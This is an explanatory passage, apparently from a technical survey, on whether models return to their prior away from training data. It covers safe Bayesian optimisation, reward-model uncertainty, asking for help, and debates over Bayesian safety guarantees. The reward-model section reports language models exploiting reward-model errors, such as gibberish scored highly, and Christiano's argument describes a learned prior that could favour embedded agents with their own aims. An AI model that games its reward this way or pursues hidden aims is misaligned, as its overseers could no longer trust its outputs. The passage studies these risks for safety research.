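The researchers measured each part of this explanation in networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. As they rotated the digits or added noise to the photographs, the signal in the later layers became smaller, and a smaller share of the features lay in the directions to which the weights respond most. When they set the signal at a late layer to zero, the output was close to the optimal constant solution. They found similar trends in a larger network trained on ImageNet and in smaller networks with and without normalisation layers.

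Kang and colleagues also offer a partial proof for deep ReLU networks without biases in the hidden layers. With two classes, an exponential loss and idealised gradient descent, each weight matrix in a sufficiently deep and wide network ends up responding strongly to almost only one direction. If the features of unfamiliar inputs lie outside that direction at any layer, the final output must be small. Kang and colleagues hypothesise that the features do lie outside it, but the theorem does not prove this.

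If the network's last layer has a bias, that bias is proportional to the sum of the labels (−1 or +1) of the training points closest to the decision boundary. If these labels are representative of the whole training set, the bias favours the more common class. This determines only the sign of the bias, so it does not show that the network's output matches the class frequencies in the training set.

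#### Exceptions

Adversarial images, which are altered to mislead the network, moved predictions further from the constant. The features of these images were larger than normal at every layer, perhaps because the alteration aligns them with the weights.

The other exception was impulse noise, a non-adversarial corruption that drastically changes scattered pixels. Kang and colleagues tested a network trained to estimate age from photographs of faces. Its predictions drifted towards the constant when they blurred the faces. But when they added impulse noise, the features grew instead, and the predicted ages moved away from the constant, rising with the amount of noise. The researchers suggest that the network may have learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

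Both exceptions fit the proposed mechanism, since the features grew in each case. But they also show why the tendency is hard to rely on, because an input can be unfamiliar as a whole and still contain a strong version of something the network responds to. Kang and colleagues say they cannot yet characterise when the drift occurs or how far it goes.

### How this fits with the ReLU theorem

The same network can show this drift and satisfy the theorem of Hein and colleagues that a ReLU classifier becomes certain along almost every ray, because the two involve different changes to the input. In the theorem, the input keeps its direction and grows without limit. A sketch or a blurred face differs from the training images mostly in its pattern, and its pixel values stay in the usual range. The partial proof by Kang and colleagues also assumes inputs of bounded size.

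In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies every score by the same number. Suppose a network with two classes gives a score gap of 5 for a familiar image and 0.5 for an unfamiliar image of the same overall size. It is 99.3% confident about the familiar image and 62% confident about the unfamiliar one, as a drift toward the prior would suggest. Multiplying the unfamiliar image's pixel values by 20 would raise the gap to 10 and the confidence to 99.995%.

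In the synthetic tests by Grefsrud and colleagues, the furthest points were roughly 40 to 170 times as far from the origin as a typical training point, so the theorem is the better guide there. The number of input dimensions probably matters too. In two dimensions, an unfamiliar point can differ from the data in little besides its distance and direction from the origin. A photograph has thousands of pixels, so there are many patterns to which the trained weights barely respond. Kang and colleagues restrict their hypothesis to high-dimensional inputs.

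The kind of change a system will encounter matters to its engineers. A camera's pixel values have a maximum, but a sensor reading, a price or an unscaled measurement may not. A network could therefore make predictions with low confidence on strange photographs but high confidence on an extreme reading from a faulty sensor.

### Making the constant a cautious default

If predictions drift towards a known constant, a designer can choose a loss for which that constant leads to a safe action. Kang and colleagues tested this on image classification with an option to abstain. A correct label scored 1 point, a wrong label scored −4, and abstaining scored 0. Labelling an image is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 80%.

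They trained one network to predict the reward of each action and chose the action with the highest prediction. For CIFAR-10, with ten equally common classes, the average reward for always choosing the same label is

$$0.1\times1+0.9\times(-4)=-3.5,$$

while for abstaining it is 0. A network whose predictions have drifted all the way to these averages will abstain. An ordinary classifier that always picks its most probable label never abstains, however close its probabilities are to the training frequencies.

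On four image datasets, the two approaches earned similar rewards on familiar images. As the images became less familiar, the network that predicted rewards abstained more often and outperformed the other approach by a growing margin. Its rewards came fairly close to those of an oracle, a classifier with the best possible confidence threshold, which the researchers had calibrated on the unfamiliar images.

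The comparison omits an obvious baseline, an ordinary classifier that abstains when its confidence is below 80% and has no access to the unfamiliar images. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the gain came from training on rewards and how much from being allowed to abstain. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their method is probably not the best for this task. They offer it to illustrate how the choice of loss affects behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

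The default is to abstain only if the label frequencies and rewards make abstaining the best constant choice. If 95% of the training images belonged to one class, always choosing that class would earn $0.95-0.05\times4=0.75$ on average, which is more than abstaining earns. A network that had reverted to its constant output would then give every unfamiliar image the common label, so one trained on medical scans of mostly healthy patients would label unfamiliar scans "healthy".

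## Safety decisions that rely on uncertainty away from data

Returning to the prior changes only a model's predictions. A system that uses the model becomes cautious only if its decision rule turns uncertain predictions into cautious actions. For example, suppose the earlier GP with a single reading of 2 at the origin predicts the benefit of an action, with negative values meaning harm, and the system acts only if the posterior mean minus two posterior standard deviations is above zero.

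| Distance from the reading | Mean minus two standard deviations | Mean plus two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| 0.8 | −0.1 | 2.8 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
| 3 | −2.0 | 2.0 |

The lower bound reaches zero at a distance of about 0.74. The system does not act beyond that distance, even though no one specified which inputs it should avoid.

A rule that chooses the action with the highest upper bound would pick a distance of about 0.8, just past the point where the cautious rule stops. Such rules are common in Bayesian optimisation because an action with a high upper bound is likely to be either good or informative. In *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) point out that GP-UCB, a well-known rule of this kind, does not restrict which actions it tries, and in their experiments it tried unsafe ones.

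A prior mean that is too favourable can also make the system incautious far from the data. If the prior mean were 3 instead of 0, the lower bound there would be $3-2=1$, and the system would act on any unfamiliar input. This happens whenever the prior mean is more than two prior standard deviations above the threshold. An engineer could accidentally cause this by setting the prior mean to the average of readings from normal operation, which are mostly good because the operators avoided anything dangerous.

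The cautious rule also fails if the variance grows away from the data but the mean does not return to the prior. For the Bayesian straight line with a reading of 2 at $x=1$, the mean minus two standard deviations is about $1.2x$ for positive $x$, so the system acts no matter how far it is from its only reading.

### Exploring from a safe starting point

A system that stops at 0.74 collects no data on whether the actions beyond it are safe. Sui and colleagues designed the SafeOpt algorithm to extend the set of known safe actions step by step. One application was choosing electrical stimulation patterns for patients with spinal cord injuries, where a bad choice can be painful.

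SafeOpt needs at least one action that the user already knows to be safe, meaning that its value $f(x)$ is at least a threshold $h$. After each noisy reading, a GP gives every action an interval that extends $\beta$ posterior standard deviations either side of the posterior mean. Let $\ell(x)$ be the lower end of that interval. A new action $x'$ joins the safe set if some action $x$ already in the set satisfies

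$$\ell(x)-L\,d(x,x')\ge h,$$

where $d$ is the distance between the actions and $L$, the Lipschitz constant, is the most that $f$ can change per unit of distance. In the running example, with $\beta=2$, $h=0$ and $L=2$, the lower bound of 1.2 at the reading certifies every action within 0.6.

From the safe set, SafeOpt selects the actions that might be the best and those whose readings might enlarge the set, then tries whichever has the widest interval. It therefore favors uncertain actions, but only among those certified as safe. Sui and colleagues prove that, with a probability the user chooses, SafeOpt tries only safe actions and eventually gets close to the best action it can safely reach. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extends the theory to several safety limits at once, for use in robotics.

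The original algorithm requires the GP to be accurate for actions in the safe set, and it uses the Lipschitz constant to limit how far it expands beyond that set. Some popular robotics versions drop the Lipschitz constant and certify an action if its own lower bound is above $h$. In those versions, the return to the prior prevents the algorithm from certifying distant actions. A squared exponential kernel guarantees that return, but safety still depends on how well the prior interval covers the true values.

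### How wide the intervals have to be

The guarantee depends on $\beta$, the number of standard deviations in the interval. For the proof, Sui and colleagues use

$$\beta^2=2B+300\,\gamma_t\ln^3(t/\delta),$$

where $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure, $\gamma_t$ is the most information that $t$ readings could provide about the function, and $B$ limits how tall and wiggly the function can be. For a single reading like the one in the example and a failure probability of 1%, the formula gives a $\beta$ of more than 100. With intervals that wide, SafeOpt could certify nothing beyond its starting point.

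Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) report in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that every implementation they know of replaces the formula for $\beta$ with a rule of thumb, usually a constant such as 2, 3 or 4, which voids the guarantee. To measure the effect, they generated 100 functions on the interval from −2 to 2 and fitted a GP to 100 noisy readings taken between 0 and 1, repeating this 10,000 times for each function. With $\beta=2$, the true function fell outside the GP's intervals at one or more points in 27% of the fits. The GP had the correct kernel and length scale, so errors in those did not cause the failures.

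The quantity that $B$ limits explains how this can happen. Each kernel defines a family of functions, called its reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), which contains weighted sums of copies of the kernel, $f(x)=\sum_i\alpha_i k(x,x_i)$. The size of such a function, its RKHS norm, is given by

$$\lVert f\rVert_k^2=\sum_{i,j}\alpha_i\alpha_j\,k(x_i,x_j).$$

If the prior variance is 1, a single bump of height 10 has a norm of 10, and no function can exceed its norm at any input.

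Far from the data, a GP with prior mean 0 and prior variance 1 gives the interval from $-\beta$ to $\beta$. This interval must contain the true value if $\beta$ is at least as large as the function's norm. The functions in the experiment had a norm of 10, so they could take values well outside the interval from −2 to 2 given by $\beta = 2$. Three quarters of the tested range lay outside the region with readings, up to 14 length scales away, where the GP had fully returned to its prior. A model can therefore return to its prior in line with the theory and still wrongly indicate that a point is safe.

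Newer results allow much narrower intervals. With $B$ now a bound on the norm itself, noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, and $K$ for the prior covariances between the readings, Fiedler and colleagues use a bound that reduces for Gaussian noise to

$$\beta=B+\sqrt{\ln\det\!\big(I+K/\sigma^2\big)+2\ln(1/\delta)}.$$

For the single reading and a failure probability of 1%, this is $B+3.4$. If $B=2$, the lower bound at the reading is 0.19, just enough to certify it. If $B=10$, the lower bound is −2.2. Whether exploration can proceed from the same reading therefore depends on $B$, which the user must supply before seeing any data.

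Fiedler and colleagues argue that nobody can currently derive that number from ordinary engineering knowledge. If it is set very high, the algorithm gets stuck. Trial and error can't be used to estimate it either, because the algorithm is supposed to prevent failed trials.

### Safety without the Gaussian process

The repair proposed by Fiedler and colleagues, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), removes the GP from the safety check. It assumes that the noise never exceeds a known bound $E$. After a reading $y$ at $x$, it adds an action $x'$ to the safe set if

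$$y-E-L\,d(x,x')\ge h.$$

The proof is that the true value at $x$ is at least $y-E$ and can fall by at most $L\,d(x,x')$ between $x$ and $x'$. If $y=2$, $E=0.5$, $L=2$ and $h=0$, every action within 0.75 of $x$ is safe. The GP still helps choose which safe action to try next, but a bad kernel, length scale or $\beta$ can now only slow the search.

The researchers ran each version 10,000 times on each of 100 functions with a norm of 10. Final performance is the value of the action the algorithm estimates to be best, on a scale where the safety threshold is 0% and the function's maximum is 100%.

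| Version | Runs that never started | Runs with a safety violation | Violations on the worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, $\beta=2$ | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, newer formula, $B=2.5$ | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, newer formula, $B=10$ | 30.4% | 0 | 0 | 82.5% |
| SafeOpt, newer formula, $B=20$ | 68.3% | 0 | 0 | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0 | 0 | 90.9% |

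Even with the correct value of $B$, SafeOpt was so conservative that nearly a third of the runs never started. Safety violations also returned when SafeOpt used the correct norm but a length scale four times too long.

LoSBO's zero violations follow from its theorem, since the researchers calculated $L$ from the true functions and added a 10% margin. A real user has to get $L$ another way. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest physical knowledge or detailed simulations, and leave practitioners to judge each case. LoSBO also lacks SafeOpt's guarantee of eventually finding a good action, although the researchers never saw it fail to explore.

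*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) keeps the GP in the safety check and estimates the norm from the data. The algorithm generates many random functions that fit the readings, calculates their norms, and sets the bound $B$ near the top of the range. A recurrent neural network can raise the estimate further, but the proof doesn't depend on it. The theorem requires at least 64 random functions to give 99% confidence that $B$ is large enough with 90% probability.

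The theorem assumes that the true function's norm is a random draw from the same distribution as the norms of the generated functions. The method therefore depends on an unknown distribution instead of an unknown norm. If real controllers behave more erratically than the generated functions, $B$ can be too small. Tokmak and colleagues report better performance and safety than SafeOpt on simulated robots and a real inverted pendulum. These results support the method for such systems but do not test the assumption in general.

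### Reward models for language models

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second network that scores answers. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learns scores for which the probability that people prefer answer $y$ to answer $y'$ is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))}}.$$

Training then adjusts the language model to produce answers that score highly. This tends to push its answers away from those that people compared, because the optimisation also finds answers whose scores are too high.

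Suppose every answer has a true value of 0, and the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 on familiar answers and 1 on unfamiliar ones. The highest score among 100 familiar answers averages about 0.25, while the highest among 100 unfamiliar answers averages about 2.5. Choosing the answer with the highest score therefore favours unfamiliar answers, although they are no better.

Subtracting two standard deviations from every score may not be enough. Even if the standard deviations were known exactly, the best unfamiliar answer would still score about 0.5 after the penalty, compared with 0.05 for the best familiar one. If the reward model instead returned to a prior mean of 0 and a prior standard deviation of 1, every unfamiliar answer would score −2 after the penalty. Protection against this kind of optimisation therefore requires both the mean and the variance to return to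 sensible values.

#### Ensembles that share a pretrained model

*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) describes earlier work in which language models learned to produce gibberish that reward models scored highly. The usual remedy is to penalise the language model for departing from its pretrained version, but this may also limit what it can learn. Gleave and Irving tested whether the reward model's uncertainty could help. They used an ensemble of reward models, each of which started from the same pretrained language model with a new random final layer and trained on a different random half of the human comparisons between summaries.

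The ensemble's overall probabilities were well calibrated, but the disagreement between its members predicted its errors poorly. To measure those errors, Gleave and Irving trained a separate model on all the comparisons and treated its probabilities as the truth. The rank correlation between the ensemble's variance and its error was at most 0.36. In a separate test, choosing which comparisons to label by the ensemble's disagreement worked no better than choosing them at random. The models had at most 1.3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

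Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too similar because they shared a pretrained model. This similarity would matter most far from the comparisons, where nothing in the fine-tuning data makes the members differ. If feature collapse gives an unfamiliar answer similar features to a good one, all the members may score it highly.

Thomas Coste and colleagues found in 2024 that ensembles reduced the over-optimisation of reward models. In *Helping or Herding?*, Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles generalised better when their members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in fine-tuning, which fits Gleave and Irving's suspicion. But language models still learned to exploit errors that all the members shared. These ensembles are not guaranteed to return to a prior, and in practice they can fail to do so, as when their members agree on a wrong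 answer.

#### Bayesian heads and the current comparison

Some researchers have replaced the ensemble with a Laplace approximation. In 2024, Adam Yang and colleagues applied it to a low-rank adapter (a small set of weights added to a model). In 2025, Nirjhar Das and colleagues, and separately Matteo Cercola and colleagues, used a Bayesian linear layer on top of a language model, mainly to decide which comparisons to collect.

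*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four methods on the same data: an ensemble of 20 small networks on top of a fixed language model, an ensemble of 8 low-rank adapters, Monte Carlo dropout, and a Bayesian linear layer. It uses language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, but tests the adapters and dropout only up to 4 billion. Each method gives every answer a score and an interval. A preference counts as confident if the two answers' intervals do not overlap.

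The Bayesian layer did best in most settings, but the ensemble of small networks did better when both were trained on one of the three preference datasets. The choice of starting model mattered more than the method. Methods that kept the language model fixed did much better when it had already been trained as a reward model on about 26 million comparisons. Larger models gave diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to greater overconfidence.

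Their main score rewards confident correct preferences and penalises confident wrong ones:

$$\frac{C_T}{a+0.2(1-a)}-\frac{C_F}{(1-a)+0.2a},$$

where $a$ is the accuracy and $C_T$ and $C_F$ are the shares of all preferences that are confident and right, and confident and wrong. This can favour a model that never admits doubt. With 80% accuracy, a model that is confident about everything scores 0.40, while one that is confident about half of its right answers and a quarter of its wrong ones scores 0.34. The researchers partly guard against this by choosing settings only from those that meet limits on calibration error.

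The Bayesian layer's formula shows when it returns to its prior. If $z$ is the list of features that the language model computes for an answer, the variance of the score is

$$z^\top\Big(\sum_i(z_i^+-z_i^-)(z_i^+-z_i^-)^\top+\lambda I\Big)^{-1}z,$$

where $z_i^+$ and $z_i^-$ belong to the preferred and rejected answers in comparison $i$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the prior. If $z$ points in a direction in which no compared pair differed, the variance equals its prior value, $\lVert z\rVert^2/\lambda$. In any other direction, the ratio of posterior to prior variance stays the same however large $z$ becomes, as with the Bayesian straight line. The layer is also vulnerable to feature collapse.

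To save computation, this version also leaves out a weight on each comparison. The full Laplace formula multiplies each term in the sum by this weight, which is at most 1/4. So where the comparisons dominate the prior, the standard deviation is at most half what the full formula would give.

*RewardUQ* evaluates reward models on RewardBench, a standard collection of preference tests, and does not train language models against those reward models. Its results therefore show which uncertainty estimates work on a fixed set of answers, but not whether those estimates stay reliable when training exploits the reward models' errors, or whether the predictions return to a prior as answers become less familiar.

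### Asking for help and falling back

An agent that detects an unfamiliar situation can hand the decision to a person or take an action already known to be safe. Benjamin Plaut, an AI safety researcher, argues that agents will need to do this because training data cannot settle every question. For example, if a coffee-making robot has trained only on empty worktops, its data are consistent with breaking a vase being good, bad or irrelevant, and fitting the data better would not reveal which is true.

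The GP rule from the start of this section could work this way, by asking whenever the lower bound is below zero. If every request returned a reading of 2, each would make the area within about 0.74 length scales safe to act in. About 70 requests would then cover a line 100 length scales long. A ten-dimensional cube only 10 length scales wide would need more than 70 billion, if each reading certified only its own surroundings. An agent that returns to its prior this quickly can act mostly without asking only if most situations it meets are close to ones it has already asked about.

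Plaut, Hanlin Zhu and Stuart Russell proved in 2025 that an agent can learn from a mentor in an environment where some mistakes are irreversible. Over time, the agent's performance approaches the mentor's, and the share of decisions on which it asks for help goes to zero. The proof assumes that what the agent learns about one input carries over to similar inputs, much as SafeOpt does through its Lipschitz constant. In 2026, Sarah Liaw and Plaut used stronger assumptions to prove a related result for an agent that has a safe fallback instead of a mentor. Neither result requires a network that returns to its prior.

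A fallback has to be safe in the situation where the agent uses it. Doing nothing may be safe for a robot in a kitchen but not for a car on a motorway. Similarly, the default of Kang and colleagues' abstaining classifier was cautious only because the rewards made it so.

Experiments also show that distance from the data can be the wrong thing to detect. In the video game CoinRun, the agent should collect a coin, which was always next to the right-hand wall during training. When the coin is somewhere else, the agent may run to the wall and ignore it. In 2024, Tu Trinh, Plaut and colleagues tested whether the agent could use methods for detecting out-of-distribution inputs to decide when to ask for help. Sophisticated methods worked poorly, and a simple rule of asking for help after a long time on a level without finishing it worked better.

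Each part of such a level looks familiar, but the situation calls for a different goal. A model that returned perfectly to its prior far from the training images might therefore remain confident here. The time-based rule avoids this problem by checking for lack of progress, but it would act too late if the agent's first mistake were irreversible.

The probabilities a language model gives its answers are an obvious signal for when it should ask for help. Plaut and colleagues found that, on multiple-choice questions, these probabilities were well calibrated after pretraining but not after the further training that turns a model into a chatbot. The chatbots' probabilities still helped predict which answers were correct. A developer could therefore use them to choose which questions to pass to a person, but would have to set the threshold from test results instead of assuming that answers given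 a 90% probability are right 90% of the time.

In 2025, Vamshi Krishna Bonagiri, Plaut and colleagues tried a more direct approach with language-model agents, which tended to act even when there was danger. They told the agents that quitting was allowed, and that they should quit if they could not rule out harmful consequences. On scales from 0 to 3, this raised the average safety score by 0.4 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. The method relies on the agents' own judgement of risk and does not estimate distance from the training data, so the improvement is not evidence that the agents' predictions return to a prior.

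## Arguments over whether returning to the prior is the right standard

Methods that use prior reversion for safety assume that a model's predictions should be very uncertain far from its data. Several researchers dispute this, and some of them doubt that better uncertainty estimates would make AI much safer.

### Knowledge that carries over

Charlie Steiner, an AI alignment researcher, gave a counterexample in 2023. A classifier trained only on digits is given the letter "B". This might be an 8, or perhaps a 13 squashed together, but it surely isn't a 2. Giving all ten digits equal probability would discard that information. Steiner was discussing a network whose predictions were close to uniform on images that weren't digits, a result that counts as a success on the usual tests.

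Suppose that when people write something like a "B" in a digit field on a form, they mean an 8 in 70% of cases and each other digit equally often in the rest. Predicting these frequencies gives an average log loss of 1.27, compared with 2.30 for a uniform prediction.

But if the writer meant a letter, no digit is right and the classifier should abstain. Ten probabilities that add up to 1 cannot express both "this is probably not a digit" and "if it is one, it is probably an 8". With an extra label for "not a digit", a model could express both by giving, for example, 60% to that label, 30% to 8 and 10% to the other digits together. A "B" is also close to an 8 in shape, so a Gaussian process on features that capture shape could favour 8 here and still return to its prior far from the data. The example is therefore a stronger argument against uniform predictions for everything unfamiliar than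 against returning to the prior.

D'Angelo and Henning argue more broadly that a prior which generalises well can lower uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs. They fitted two GPs to data from a periodic function, one with a squared exponential kernel and one with a periodic kernel. The GP with the periodic kernel had the lower squared error on held-out data (0.014 against 0.029) and the higher log marginal likelihood (−23.5 against −27.6). But its uncertainty did not reflect where the data lay, so it was useless for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

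They explain the conflict with a PAC-Bayes bound, a guarantee on a model's average error on new data from the same source. The bound gets tighter as this sum gets smaller:

$$N\beta R+\mathrm{KL}(\text{posterior}\,\Vert\,\text{prior}),$$

where $N$ is the number of readings, $R$ the average training error and $\beta$ a constant. A prior concentrated on periodic functions doesn't have to change much to fit periodic data, so the second term is small. High uncertainty away from the data needs a prior with many functions that agree at the data and differ elsewhere, which spreads its probability more thinly.

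The conflict is milder if the modeller is unsure of the details of the pattern. Suppose a wave of height 1 peaks at the last reading, and the data determine its frequency with a standard deviation of 1%. The mean prediction $n$ whole periods later is

$$e^{-2\pi^2(0.01n)^2},$$

which is 0.82 after 10 periods, 0.29 after 25 and 0.01 after 50. As in the earlier network of sine units with uncertain frequencies, the mean returns to zero, but only after the model has made use of the pattern for many periods. The variance settles at 0.5, whatever it was before the data, because the model still knows the wave's height.

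D'Angelo and Henning give an extreme example with two candidate functions, in which the data rule out one and leave certainty everywhere. That certainty is correct if there really are only two possibilities. A less confident modeller might give periodicity a prior probability of 10% and the squared exponential kernel 90%. In the periodic experiment, the marginal likelihood was about 58 times higher for the periodic kernel, which would raise its probability from 10% to 87%. Far from the data, the prediction would be a mixture, with 87% of the weight on the continued wave and 13% on the prior.

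Returning to the prior is right when the modeller believes that values far from the data are unrelated to those near it, but Bayes' rule doesn't require that belief.

D'Angelo and Henning conclude that the trade-off might make Bayesian networks undesirable for detecting unfamiliar inputs. A designer can avoid the trade-off by using separate models for prediction and detection, as in the earlier combination of a classifier with density models. The predictor can then use any knowledge that extends beyond the data.

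### When distance measures the wrong thing

An agent can also fail on inputs that look familiar, as in the CoinRun levels with a moved coin. Commenters in the forum thread *Is there a ML agent that abandons it's utility function out-of-distribution* argued over whether a distance check could still prevent most such failures. One proposed an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input and reconstructs it. If the amount it cannot compress exceeds a threshold, a simpler controller stops the machine. For example, if a factory robot chasing a dropped part opened the emergency exit, it would stop because daylight and open sky don't compress well into a representation of factory scenes.

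Another commenter replied with a case in which the same check fails. Someone installs a new machine with its own AI features, and the robot has never trained alongside another AI. The machine may look enough like factory equipment to compress well, even though the robot's training didn't cover how to behave around such a machine. Making the compressed representation small enough for the training data to cover it thoroughly would not solve this, because a new situation could be compressed to the same point as a familiar one with a different meaning.

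The first commenter then suggested that the robot also predict its next sensor readings, compare them with the actual readings, and stop if the accumulated error became unusually large. This would catch a machine that looks ordinary but moves in unexpected ways. But like the earlier time-based rule, it can act too late, and it misses an agent that predicts its surroundings correctly while pursuing the wrong goal. For example, a CoinRun agent that runs past the coin to the wall may predict every frame of the run correctly.

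Another comment in the thread suggests that one distance may not be enough even in principle, because a model relies on many abstractions, and those behind its good behaviour may fail sooner than those behind its abilities. A robot outside the factory, for example, might still grip objects well even when its criteria for choosing them no longer make sense.

Adding an input can let a distance check account for some hidden changes. Suppose the kernel of the GP with a single reading of 2 is multiplied by a squared exponential in time with a length scale of one year. The posterior mean at the reading's location then falls from 1.82 on the day of the reading to 1.10 after a year and 0.02 after three years. Old readings from a drifting instrument would thus gradually lose their influence on the predictions. However, old readings that are still correct would lose influence too, and a sudden change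 would not speed up the decay. The designer must also think of the missing input, which is harder for a changed goal than for the passage of time.

### A prior that nobody chose

Where the data have no influence, the prior determines the whole prediction, so its faults matter most there. Some faults are mistakes of scale, like the earlier weight prior that made error bars a thousand times too wide. In 2020, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that there is a deeper problem: fitting a neural network implicitly uses the wrong prior, which makes the network need more data and generalise in ways people wouldn't endorse.

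His argument starts from universal priors, which spread probability over all computer programs. If $P$ is such a prior and $Q$ is any other computable prior, there is a constant $c>0$ such that

$$P(x)>c\,Q(x)$$

for every possible dataset $x$. With enough data, the choice between universal priors therefore stops mattering. With limited data it can matter a great deal. If $c=2^{-100}$, the total log loss of $P$ can exceed that of $Q$ by up to 100 bits. Averaged over a billion predictions, this is negligible. But it is also enough for $P$ to give the correct outcome a probability of only 1% on 15 occasions when $Q$ was nearly certain of it, and those could be the first 15 predictions in a new situation.

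Christiano worries that, in the meantime, such a prior could favour programs containing agents with their own aims. A random program is a poor starting point for beliefs about the world, and an agent that reasons carefully could work out a much better one. If a program containing such an agent is short enough, the posterior may favour it over a direct description of the world. The agent would then make the predictions about new situations, and it may generalise very differently from the people who trained the model. Christiano's argument is theoretical, and he says it is unclear how serious the problem is in practice.

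His proposed remedy is to learn a prior that people do endorse. Let $Z$ be a text of background beliefs, such as rules of logic, facts about the world and advice on extrapolating trends. The method looks for the $Z$ that maximises

$$\log \mathrm{Prior}(Z)+\sum_i\log P(y_i\mid x_i,Z).$$

People can judge how plausible $Z$ is, and they can predict one outcome $y_i$ from its input $x_i$ while assuming $Z$. Neither task requires reading the whole dataset, so networks can learn to imitate both judgements. People then use the chosen $Z$ to predict outcomes in the new situation, and a network learns to copy those predictions. The text $Z$ has to be short enough for people to use unless AI systems help them.

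This objection doesn't favour networks that fail to revert. A ReLU network that extends its last straight line also relies on an assumption that nobody chose, and that assumption is harder to inspect than a GP's mean and kernel. But the objection does show that reverting to the prior is only as safe as the prior itself. A pessimistic prior doesn't always solve this, because a system that predicts harm from everything unfamiliar may never act.

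### The dispute over Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that powerful AI systems should come with quantitative safety guarantees. Its framework has a world model that describes the effects of the system's actions, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks the system against both. Yoshua Bengio favours a version with a Bayesian world model that retains every plausible hypothesis.

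In an online discussion of the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues, one participant doubted that the Bayesian part adds much. A defender replied that handling unfamiliar situations is the core advantage of Bayesian methods, because ordinary training keeps only one hypothesis. He listed networks that had learned an accidental pattern, such as one meant to recognise types of tank that instead learned to tell night from day. In such cases several patterns fit the training data, and the network gives some of them far too much weight.

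The sceptic answered that a Bayesian posterior has the same problem if it uses the same prior. Networks drawn from that posterior would share the accidental pattern, much as the members of an ensemble do. If another prior is better, developers could train an ordinary network with a penalty that approximates it.

A calculation with the tank example supports both of them. Suppose the rule "type A was photographed by day" and the correct rule about the tank's shape fit every training photograph equally well. By Bayes' rule, their relative probabilities are then the same in the posterior as in the prior. If the prior favours the daylight rule by 999 to 1, there is a 99.5% chance that five networks drawn from the posterior all use it. The exact posterior keeps the correct rule, as the defender wants, but with a probability of only 0.1%, so the averaged prediction gives a night photograph of type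 A a 99.9% probability of being the wrong type.

The defender conceded that a Bayesian learner with a network's prior should behave, in the limit, like a large ensemble. But he thought the Bayesian learner might still approximate the posterior with less computation, allow proofs about learning, make very unlikely events easier to reason about, or have a prior that people can read and change. The sceptic found only the readable prior valuable, and thought an ensemble of readable models would provide most of that benefit.

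Part of this disagreement is about which methods to call Bayesian. *Deep Ensembles as Approximate Bayesian Inference* places ensembles on a spectrum with other approximations and argues that they are often closer to the exact posterior than methods labeled Bayesian. *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* supports the defender's premise, because the data are usually consistent with many different networks that perform well, and averaging over networks helps most in that situation. Neither point establishes whether the average includes the hypothesis that matters.

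The sceptic also asked how a system that deferred to a million models could ever act. The defender replied that models that differ on details can still agree on what matters. The chance that a randomly chosen building has any particular floor plan may be below one in a million, yet the building almost certainly has a door and a roof.

He added that a situation may be new to the agent but familiar to the world model that checks it. The rules of chess are much easier to learn than good play, so a position that is new to the player need not be new to a model of the rules. If the model's predictions ever proved wrong, the system could shut down.

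### Caution from disagreement instead of distance

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) use the idea of keeping all plausible hypotheses to bound the probability of harm. They compare the hypotheses to a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory of the world. A majority vote can be wrong, but the highest harm estimate on the committee is never below the correct member's. A rule that uses the highest estimate has to ignore theories that the data have made very unlikely.

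Their main rule ranks the theories by posterior probability. It keeps each theory whose probability is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. The bound is the highest probability of harm under any remaining theory.

| Theory | Posterior probability | Probability of harm from the action |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.1% |
| B | 25% | 0.2% |
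| C | 4% | 30% |
| D | 1% | 90% |

The chance of harm averaged over all four theories is 2.2%. With $\alpha=0.02$, the rule drops theory D and gives a bound of 30%. With $\alpha=0.005$, it keeps D and gives a bound of 90%. A system that rejects any action with more than a 5% chance of harm would allow this one if it used the average and reject it if it used either bound.

Bengio and colleagues prove that the bound holds at every step, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if

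$$\alpha<\delta\,P(\tau^*),$$

where $P(\tau^*)$ is the prior probability of the true theory. The proof relies on the fact that data generated by the true theory rarely count heavily against it. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its posterior probability never falls below $\delta P(\tau^*)$, so the rule never drops it. The data need not be independent, and their distribution may change over time.

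The condition is demanding, because for a 5% chance of failure, $\alpha=0.02$ requires the true theory to have a prior probability above 40%. The theorem also requires a countable list of theories that includes the true one. A GP with a squared exponential kernel doesn't meet this requirement, because it gives every individual function zero probability.

For independent observations from a fixed source, a simpler rule works once there are enough data. It picks the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and probability of harm, which is theory C in the table. Once the true theory has the highest posterior probability, the rule can pick a different theory only if that theory assigns a higher probability to harm. The theorem doesn't give how many observations this takes.

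Neither rule uses distance from the data. The system may take an action, no matter how different it is from past ones, if every remaining theory predicts that it is safe, and may refuse an action similar to past ones if one remaining theory predicts harm. In a GP with a decaying kernel, disagreement and distance are correlated, but in the example with two candidate functions they are not.

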